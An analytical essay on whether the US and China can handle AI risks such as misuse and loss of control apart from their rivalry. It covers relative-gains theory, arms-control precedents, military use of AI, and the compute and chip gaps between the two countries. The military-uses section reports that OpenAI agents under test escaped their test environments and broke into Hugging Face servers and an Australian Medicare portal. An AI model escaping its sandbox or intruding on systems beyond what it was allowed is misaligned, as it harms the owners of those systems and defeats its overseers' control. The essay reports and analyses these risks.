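# Can AI risk be separated from US–China competition over military and economic power?

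## What would it mean to separate AI risk from the US–China rivalry?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and compete to gain wealth and military power from it. Both governments also worry about its dangers. Terrorists might use an AI model to design a pathogen, criminals might use one to break into a power grid, and people might lose control of future systems. AI was first on the agenda of a US–China summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi endorsed a formal dialogue on AI when Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026.

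Officials and scholars disagree about how far talks on AI risk can get while the rivalry lasts. Sceptics point out that AI is one of the main things the US and China are competing for, so any limit on it can look like a concession to the other side. Others reply that a runaway AI system or an engineered plague would hurt both countries whoever is ahead, and that the two governments can deal with those dangers without first settling who leads.

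### The terms of the dispute

In this debate, restraint means any limit a state accepts on AI it could otherwise build, train, deploy or sell. Examples include a six-month halt to training large models and a rule that companies must wait for government tests before they release one. A phone line between two ministers does not count, since both countries can still build whatever they like. A government can restrain its own companies without asking for anything in return, or it can make its restraint conditional on its rival's.

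Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI system acts against the wishes of its operators, and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) therefore classifies loss of control as a malfunction rather than malicious use. It defines the term more narrowly, as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition to keep emergency planning focused on catastrophes. The broader definition works better for diplomacy because governments may want to hear about a failure well before it becomes a catastrophe.

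The United States and China share only part of the danger from AI misuse. If Chinese military hackers used an AI model to attack American networks, Washington would call that misuse, but it would also be part of the rivalry. The danger they share comes from people outside both governments. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, focused on this shared danger in May 2026, when he told CNBC that the planned talks should keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

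People can misuse existing AI, but much of the worry about loss of control concerns systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Expected timelines have shortened a good deal since then, and many people now expect AGI within ten years.

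Détente is a general relaxation of tension between rival powers across many issues. The standard example is the US–Soviet thaw of the 1970s. At the 1972 Moscow summit, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and a first agreement on strategic arms. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* points out that the United States kept competing with the Soviet Union throughout détente. Rivals can also make some deals without détente. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the ban on most nuclear tests both date from 1963, years before the thaw.

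### Strong and weak separability

AI risk is separable from the US–China rivalry if the two countries can negotiate and keep agreements on it while the wider rivalry continues. Climate talks did not stay separate in this sense. China suspended them in August 2022 in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which was unrelated to climate. An AI agreement that lapsed at every quarrel over tariffs or arms sales would not be separate either. *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026), an Associated Press report republished by ABC News, cites Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as saying that the conversation on AI is already getting caught in the ups and downs of the broader relationship.

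The claim that AI risk can be separated from the US–China rivalry has a strong and a weak version. Strong separability holds that the two governments can handle AI risk as a whole apart from their rivalry. They could agree on whatever measures the danger required, even a cap on the most capable systems, while still disagreeing about everything else. A single good counterexample would refute this. Weak separability holds only that some measures can be handled this way, so one good example is enough to establish it. How much the weak claim matters depends on which measures qualify, since it could be true even if the only separable measures barely reduced the danger.

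Much recent writing stays close to the weak claim. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. A Chinese perspective in China-US Focus similarly holds that strategic trust is unrealistic but limited cooperation on particular risks is feasible. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, explain why AI risk is hard to separate fully from the rivalry. Both countries want humanity to survive, but their interests diverge over the distribution of power, and the same event often affects both survival and power. Brundage and Werner therefore reject a rule under which the two countries would compete on all capabilities and share all safety work.

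Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, come closer to the strong claim. They argue that once the leading nations understand the risks of a race to AGI, their overall incentives favour international regulation. But they argue this partly because a deal would also lower the chance of the opponent winning outright. On that view, the rivalry is one of the motives for an agreement, so the parties never really set it aside.

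Smallpox and climate change are the usual contrasts with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, which was declared eradicated in 1980, and eradication gave neither superpower an edge over the other. Cutting emissions costs money, and a country that cuts faster than its rival may lose some industry to it, though the loss is usually modest and slow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that climate change and AI both set immediate economic interests against collective safety, but that AI has "more immediate competitive implications". The three problems therefore differ in how much addressing them affects the balance between rivals, from not at all for smallpox to a great deal for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, groups climate change, nuclear security and AI safety together as problems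 that no geopolitical bloc can solve alone. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle how much one bloc would lose relative to another by solving them.

### The argument against separability

In premises, the sceptics' case runs as follows.

1. AI is a main source of military and economic power.
2. Restraint slows the development or use of AI in the state that accepts it.
3. Restraint slows one of the two countries more than the other, or neither can check that the other is complying.
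4. Governments weigh their position relative to a rival above safety that both would share.

Therefore each government will treat limits on AI as concessions in the rivalry, and the two cannot handle AI risk apart from it.

The Trump administration has explicitly endorsed the first premise. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", opens by describing a race for global dominance and ties victory to prosperity and national security. The plan states, in a passage reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Trump's preamble, quoted in Carvao (2025), adds that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power". The plan adopts the second premise less openly. The first item under its first pillar is removing red tape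 and onerous regulation, on the assumption that rules slow innovation.

The administration does not deny the dangers, and its plan also has sections on biosecurity and on research into controlling AI systems. But the administration treats these mostly as work for Americans and their allies, and it also plans to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* comes closest to stating the whole argument. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wrote it shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He grants that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries, but he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists. He estimates that China is eight months behind and says its leaders think they can catch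 up. He therefore considers them very unlikely to accept a limit that would stop them from doing so, and says that if they did accept one, the United States would have no way to check that they kept to it.

McGuire eventually wants an agreement on AI safety, but he would first tighten export controls on chips until the American lead grows to eighteen or twenty-four months, and negotiate seriously after that. He expects that a China so far behind would see limits on American AI as in its own interest. His plan makes an agreement depend on a shift in the capability balance (how the AI-related power of the United States compares with China's), so it ties AI risk very closely to the rivalry.

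If Premise 4 is true of even one of the two governments, that is enough to block a deal, and there is some evidence for it on both sides. Trump has repeatedly said that "whoever wins AI, wins". McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. International relations scholars discuss this weighing of one's own gain against a rival's as "relative gains".

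Even if all four premises are true, the argument applies only to restraint. It counts against strong separability, since handling AI risk as a whole would surely involve some limits, but it doesn't rule out a phone line or a joint research project. To extend the argument to such measures, a sceptic has to show that they also shift the balance of capabilities, and sometimes they do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This counts as a safety technique, but it also makes models perform better. Joint tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons carry a different risk, because they could expose national secrets.

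### The argument for separability

The opposing case needs fewer steps.

1. Loss of control and misuse would harm both countries.
2. Both governments can see this.
3. Some measures reduce the danger without moving the capability balance.

Therefore the two governments can negotiate and keep those measures while they compete over everything else.

Henry Kissinger, who had managed détente with Moscow as Nixon's national security adviser, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made a case of this kind in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (October 2023). They start from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to build weapons and "nonetheless discovered islands of shared interests". Each feared that terrorists or rogue officers might get hold of a bomb, including one of the other side's, so they discussed how they guarded their arsenals. They also banned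 tests in the atmosphere because both disliked radioactive fallout, and built the non-proliferation regime because neither wanted more nuclear states. Kissinger and Allison urged Biden and Xi to meet privately to compare their views of AI's risks and of what each country was doing about them. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks.

They rejected the strong claim. They dismissed a six-month pause, a ban on AI and a global controlling body as repeats of failed nuclear-era proposals, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They wrote that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. This is nearly the sceptics' fourth premise, though both writers advocate cooperation. They also conceded that AI is harder to limit than warheads, because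 companies lead its development, nobody can count it from a satellite, and it moves too fast for negotiations that take decades.

Rendall and colleagues offer the plainest support for the third premise. They argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to keep such systems obedient has reason to share it. Their precedent is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A lock made a Soviet bomb safer for Americans without making it more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues add that this sharing depended on early locks being simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Whether the same is true of AI control will vary by method.

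The second premise is only that governments can see a danger, not that they will act on it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. Still, before the September summit, officials and scholars in both capitals were using similar language. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said he wanted to talk to China about "avoiding shared risks". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the Associated Press that China was paying growing attention to loss of control and malicious use, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole safety debate as geopolitics.

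The two camps partly agree. McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and he approves of the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But he expects fewer other areas of shared interest between the two countries than Kissinger and Allison do. He writes that nuclear launch is probably "a class of one", the only military use of AI that both governments would willingly forgo.

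## How much of military and economic power depends on AI?

The sceptics assume that AI is a main source of military and economic power. If it weren't, a country would lose little by limiting AI, and neither government would have much reason to call a limit a concession. The assumption looks stronger for military power than for economic power. American forces already depend on AI in wartime, while the measured economic gains are small so far. AI does not yet provide much of what both governments want from it.

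### Military uses

The best evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and picks out possible targets for people to review. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) counted 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece citing Reuters, Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes.

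The Pentagon has since committed itself further to Maven. Harper reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding.

American forces clearly rely on AI, but it is harder to say how much power it gave them. There was no identical campaign without Maven to compare with, so nobody knows how many targets they would have hit anyway. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was too dangerous for most oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly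 exhausted. Maven had helped his forces get through the list faster, but they could not use it to find out whether hitting every target would end the war. Speed might matter more in a war with China, which could hit back much harder than Iran, but that is a guess, and Iran is a poor stand-in for China.

Accidents also provide some evidence about AI's usefulness in cyber operations. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. If agents can break into networks without being asked to, a military could presumably use them as weapons.

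In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) expect the combined improvements in communications, intelligence, logistics and cyber operations to matter more than weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval, though these weapons get most of the public attention. In Iran, people still reviewed targets, but Feldstein warned that they had so little time for each one that meaningful control was becoming difficult.

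Much less is publicly known about how China's military uses AI. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no campaign to compare with Iran. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. Chinese strategists call the spread of AI through the armed forces *zhinenghua*, or "intelligentisation". Ding and Dafoe cite the analyst Elsa Kania, who expects the Chinese military to keep looking for "trump card" weapons that cancel out American strengths. This is good evidence of what China wants from AI, but weak evidence of how much AI already helps it.

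### Effects on the economy

American companies are investing heavily in AI. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) made over $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they spent in 2020. He expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a lower 2026 figure for the biggest technology companies of about $670 billion, or about 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, which would be a larger share of the economy than investment in American railways or electrification was during those booms.

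Yet the spending has barely raised GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about a percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count towards US GDP. In the model, the central bank also raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, which reduces other investment such as housing. On these assumptions, the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

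A year earlier, Furman had produced a much more striking figure, calculating that the US economy hardly grew in early 2025 if data centres and information-processing technology are excluded (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That figure only shows growth with one category of spending removed, though people still quote it as proof that AI is holding up the economy. The 2026 estimate is better suited to the question because it allows for imports and for how the rest of the economy would have adjusted. Furman stresses that the 2026 estimate comes from one model.

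GDP is also a poor measure of a data centre's strategic value. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Texas adds nothing to American GDP when a company buys it, but it can still train an American model or run a system like Maven. The investment matters to the rivalry mainly because of what the United States will be able to do with the equipment.

The gains from using AI are only starting to appear. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the Federal Reserve staff, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth so far. They attribute the recent rise in American productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman thinks the first productivity gains are visible "if you squint". But Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting effects are likely, and the companies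 and their lenders are betting on them.

AI is a minor source of economic power today. The sceptics can reply that governments bargain over the power they expect to have, and that the US and Chinese governments both expect AI to give them a lot of it. That reply is fair, but it makes their argument depend on a forecast. It also doesn't specify whether the power would come from having the best model, having the most computing capacity, or using AI widely.

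### Who is ahead in late 2026?

American AI models are months ahead of Chinese ones. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates the lead at six to nine months, and McGuire estimates eight. Brookings puts Chinese models several months or more behind.

Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, cites scores from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The scores come from a public website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, which means the American model would win about 55 per cent of votes between them. People often quote the gap as 2.7 per cent, but that figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. Users asking ordinary questions may also not notice a difference that would be obvious over a long programming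 job, and Brookings reports that American models lead on long tasks, mathematics and coding.

The American advantage in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, is wider. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China, and Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. After using Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held, they put the campus's computing capacity at about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent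 of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world, and even the top of the range would be only about an eighth.

This comparison covers only two sites, so it is a poor guide to the balance between the two countries. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but China has others of similar size, and a country can have a lot of compute without a single giant site. The ratio of seven or nine to one is a better guide to the national balance.

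China's main problem is chip supply. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300. Together, these figures put Huawei's output of compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The gap between the two countries is smaller than that, since Nvidia sells to customers around the world and Chinese labs also rent or smuggle foreign chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, partly because American export controls deny its manufacturer the best chipmaking machines.

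Energy is the one input in which China is well ahead. By Wang's count, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. It also has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none. Yew and Wen (2026) suggest in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that this could help China close the gap. Cheap electricity can partly make up for inefficient chips because a country can afford to run more of them, but only if enough chips have been manufactured.

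China has also gained users. Its developers release many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many different models, American models accounted for 76 per cent of use in September 2025. A year later, according to Huxiu, Chinese models were used about three times as much as American ones. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Carollo and colleagues cite a dataset in which fewer than 6 per cent of American firms use platforms associated with open models. They add that programmers' choices may be an early sign of what others will use.

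### Leadership or diffusion?

How much these gaps matter depends on how technology turns into national power, and there are two main theories of how that happens. In the older one, a country rises by dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing industries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in a book review from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes great powers becoming hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The innovator collects most of the profit while its lead lasts and can turn that wealth into military strength.

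On this theory, a country's power depends on how advanced its best AI models are, so slowing frontier development would weaken it considerably. If the American lead is six to nine months, a one-year halt by the United States alone would probably erase it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage. Anthropic has a financial stake in the question because it sells frontier models, but many people without such a stake agree.

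The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the theory in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country benefits from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, mainly by adopting it widely. Such technologies keep improving and have uses almost everywhere, but they bring large gains only after people reorganise their work around them. Factories gained very little from replacing a steam engine with one electric motor, and much more when they gave each machine its own motor.

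Ding and Dafoe apply the idea to armies by comparing how Britain and Russia adopted electricity before and during the First World War. Russia had impressive early successes, including advanced electric mines and the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904. But it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies, and it imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted unencrypted Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

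Russia came far closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe use this comparison to answer the objection that Russia lagged simply because it was poor and badly run. It is a clever check, though they acknowledge that a single case is limited evidence.

Michael Horowitz gave a reason to expect the opposite in a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power. Ding and Dafoe count him among the scholars who think that if military AI stays close to civilian AI, it will spread quickly from leaders to laggards and narrow the gap between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that laggards can get the technology and still lack the industry and engineers to use it fully. As of 2026, Chinese labs trail American labs by months and give many of their models away, which is consistent with Horowitz's view. But a downloaded model is of limited use without chips to run it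 on, and Wang thinks the gap in compute is still widening.

Ding and Dafoe's estimate of timing looks less accurate. They suggested that the military effects of AI might not mature until around the 2050s, yet Maven's users doubled within nine months and American commanders used it to run a war. But the Pentagon officials quoted by Harper also described the sort of bottleneck the theory predicts. They complained of a shortage of secure computing and said the department was very good at tactical uses but not yet at linking its supply chains for a long war.

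If diffusion matters most, a country that slows frontier research gives up much less than the older theory implies. Most American firms barely use existing models, so wider use would bring gains for years even if nobody trained a better one. Parrack makes a related case for "pacing", or running frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. He argues that the United States could therefore give up part of its lead, match China's pace with a fraction of its compute, and use the rest for safety work and for running more AI across the economy. This could fail, he notes, if, for example, China pooled its labs' compute and American companies could not, or if export controls broke down.

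Ding's argument is about which limits the United States could accept. China has the smaller share of compute, so Beijing could see a deal that slowed research but left deployment free as a way to lock in the American advantage. Ding's theory also implies that limits on selling chips, building data centres or using AI in factories would weaken a country more, because they would slow the spread of AI through the economy, which he thinks is the source of power. Those limits could worry China in particular. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress besides the frontier, partly because Beijing wants them to, and Wang credits China with better-coordinated efforts to spread AI through its economy.

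Diffusion seems the better theory for the economy as it is now. The United States already has the best models, and their effect on productivity is still small, as Ding would expect. But AI increasingly helps to build better AI, so a lead at the frontier could compound in a way that a lead in electric motors could not. If it compounded far enough to let one country dominate the rest, a lead of a few months could matter more than decades of careful adoption.

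### AI beside Taiwan, trade and minerals

The US and China compete over more than AI, and AI is often not the most prominent issue in their direct dealings. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two sides discussed Boeing jets, farm exports and the war in Iran, and Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could create "an extremely dangerous situation". Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* mentions AI mainly in connection with a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of stealing American models. It also reports that Trump wanted calm partly because he did not want another economic shock in an election year. During the 2025 trade war, China had banned exports of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers depend on. That ban was the strongest pressure China had put on Washington, and it had little to do with how good China's AI was.

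But the disputes are hard to separate. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than modern AI, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips, so a war over the island would also threaten the supply of American compute. Trade is also tied to AI, though less completely. In September 2026 Washington was willing to bargain over ordinary trade while leaving the hardware behind its AI lead out of the talks. Each government agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China were not on the agenda, Huxiu reports.

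## When does restraint amount to a concession of relative power?

The tariff deal of September 2026 looked even because both governments cut tariffs on the same value of goods. Limits on AI are harder to match because the United States leads in both compute and models, so the same rule could weaken one country much more than the other. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s about when an uneven deal is worth refusing and why states so rarely agree to limit their arms.

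### Why a state might refuse a deal that benefits it

In the mid-1980s Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and others argued that self-interested states could cooperate without a world government. They thought the main obstacle was cheating, which international institutions could make less attractive. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) replied that they had missed a bigger obstacle, which is that a state may turn down a deal everyone would honour because its partner would gain more and could later use the extra strength against it. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco wrote that states want above all "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities".

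Grieco put the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state judges a deal by its own gain and by the gap between that gain and its rival's, and it refuses if the value it puts on the deal is below zero. A state that was not sensitive to the gap would care only about its own gain. Grieco held that states are always sensitive to the gap, and that they are more sensitive with old adversaries than with allies.

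Suppose the United States and China consider a joint limit on training AI models. Each would gain 12 points from a lower risk of disaster. The United States would lose 6 points from the limit because its companies are ahead and have more to hold back, while China would lose only 2. The net gain would be 6 for the United States and 10 for China. If the United States subtracts k points for each point by which China gains more, it values the deal at 6 − k(10 − 6), or 6 − 4k. When k is 1, the deal is worth 2 and the United States accepts. When k is above 1.5, the value is negative and it refuses, even though the deal would leave it safer and better off.

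Negotiators could rewrite the limit so that each country gives up 4. Each then gains 8, and because the gains are equal, the deal is worth 8 to each country at any value of k. Together, the two countries still give up the same total and get the same safety. The original limit was a concession to China only because it divided that total unequally. The sceptics' third premise, that restraint slows one country more than the other, therefore depends on the terms of the deal, which negotiators can sometimes change.

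They can't always do so, since China would have to agree to the new version. By the same formula, the original deal was worth 10 + 4k to China, and the new one is worth only 8. China would presumably hold out for something in between, and it would have more reason to do so the longer it expected the limit to last.

A higher k also narrows the range of deals that both countries would accept, because the more they care about the gap, the closer to equal the split has to be. If both have the same k and are dividing a total of 16, each would accept any positive share at k = 0. At k = 1.5 neither would take less than 6, and at k = 5 neither would take less than about 7.3.

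Nobody could measure the gains from an AI deal that precisely. At k = 5, if American officials suspected that a deal meant to give each country 8 really gave China 10, they would value it at 8 − 5 × 2 = −2 and reject it. They might also disagree among themselves about which country a limit favoured. A cap on frontier research would seem to weaken the United States considerably if power comes from having the best models, but much less if Ding is right that it comes from wide adoption. Such disagreement could occasionally help, if each government privately believed that it had gained more than the other.

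### When the gap matters

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal showed that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states. If each state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of the others, two states that would each gain 8 from a deal have no reason to sign it when they are the only states, because neither would pull ahead. If a third state stays outside and gains nothing, each signatory beats the average of the other two by 4. If eight states stay outside, the margin is about 7. A state that refused every deal in which a partner did well would fall behind the states that made deals.

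No third country is near the American and Chinese frontier, so AI is close to the two-state case and therefore one of the hard cases. Snidal's reassurance about larger groups also applies poorly to AI. In his argument, states that cooperate leave outsiders behind, but two countries that agreed to slow down AI development would give outsiders a chance to catch up. Outsiders would also benefit from the added safety without slowing down themselves.

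In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) explained why states worry about a rival gaining more from a deal, even if they care only about how well they do themselves. If the rival can use its extra strength to attack, the state that gained less will end up worse off. If attacking would still do the rival more harm than good, the gap is harmless and the two can cooperate.

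Powell's account is more useful for AI because it suggests estimating how much a gap should matter by what the rival could do with it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a lead of a few months in AI does not prevent the other country from retaliating. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that once both sides can strike back after any attack, neither has a purely military reason to match every increase in the other's arms. On this reasoning, modest gaps in AI shouldn't block a deal.

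Better AI could still help to win a war over Taiwan or a campaign of cyberattacks, either of which might stay below the nuclear threshold. Jervis also pointed out that superiority can matter simply because leaders think it does. In a crisis, a government may stand firm because it thinks it is ahead, or back down because it thinks it is behind. Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" could therefore come partly true if enough people in Washington and Beijing believed it.

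Absolute and relative gains are not always alternatives. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that draws on Powell's work, uses the example of a settlement between India and China in which China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Any division of a fixed good is relative, whatever goodwill follows. An AI deal would partly be a division of this kind, because only one country can be ahead. But if the deal lowered the chance of a runaway system, both countries would be safer.

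Being ahead also affects the next negotiation. Powell (2006) identifies bargaining over things that change future bargaining power as one way talks can break down into war. If China used a joint limit to catch up, it could then demand better terms, and no earlier promise would stop it. American negotiators might refuse a limit for that reason alone, even if its terms were fair at the time of signing.

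### Telling defence from attack

The deals above assume that both countries keep their word. A state that restrains itself while its rival secretly carries on is worse off than under any of the uneven deals. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited in this way, more than anything else, kept states from cooperating when both would benefit.

Jervis gives the example of a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable expense. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would only have wasted its money. The memo's author concluded that Britain should build, but Jervis notes that he never mentioned the possibility that neither country would. An argument for racing on AI that compares only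 "we build it", "they build it" and "both build it" is biased in the same way.

The British case is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma almost disappears when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A state can then give up offensive weapons and still feel safe with defences, such as forts, that can't be used for an invasion. It also gets some warning if its neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. But many weapons are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt needed them to attack Israel in 1973.

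Much military AI can also serve either attack or defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender fix them or an intruder exploit them. Maven could pick out targets for an army defending Taiwan as readily as for an army invading it. Neither country can therefore give up offensive AI and keep the defensive kind, or infer much about the other's intentions from what it buys. Nobody yet knows whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. If it does, attackers would have the advantage and offensive weapons would be hard to tell from defensive ones. Jervis considered this combination the most dangerous, because even a state that wants only to keep what it has must then behave like an aggressor.

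Jervis's theory fits AI loosely in other respects. It mainly concerns states that would be content with the status quo but can't prove it to each other. In its 2025 plan, the White House openly seeks dominance in AI, and Beijing openly seeks to bring Taiwan under its rule, so some of the hostility would remain even if both governments understood each other perfectly. Another difference is that companies build most AI to make money, so a country that limits AI, unlike one that gives up a fort, may lose income even if its rival turns out to be harmless.

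Jervis suggested two remedies, inspections and dividing a large bargain into many small ones. If each step is small, a state loses little when the other cheats, and can refuse to take the next one. Small steps should work for AI as long as progress between them is gradual. They would work less well if a rival could make a large jump before the next step.

### What inspectors learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspections may reveal too much. Arming is expensive, and a state could in principle prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But a workable deal has to be transparent enough to catch cheating and still hide enough that the inspecting side can't exploit what it learns.

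In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. As an example with invented numbers, and counting later gains the same as present ones, suppose a secret attempt to arm costs 1 and has a one in five chance of success. Success would be worth 40 more to the arming state than being caught and punished, so the attempt is worth 0.2 × 40 − 1, or 7. The watching state can offer a reward of up to 10 for keeping the deal. The arming state loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the monitors detect it. If p is the chance of detecting a failed attempt, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8p). That equals 7 when p is 62.5 per cent, so the monitors need at least that chance of detecting a failed attempt.

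Now suppose that the inspectors could reach a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating before they learned enough to make an attack or an arms build-up worthwhile. Both states would then accept any chance of detection between 62.5 and 70 per cent. More important capabilities require closer inspection because a state gains more by cheating. If a successful cheat would gain 50 instead of 40, the inspectors would need an 87.5 per cent chance of detection, and the deal would fail because this exceeds the 70 per cent limit.

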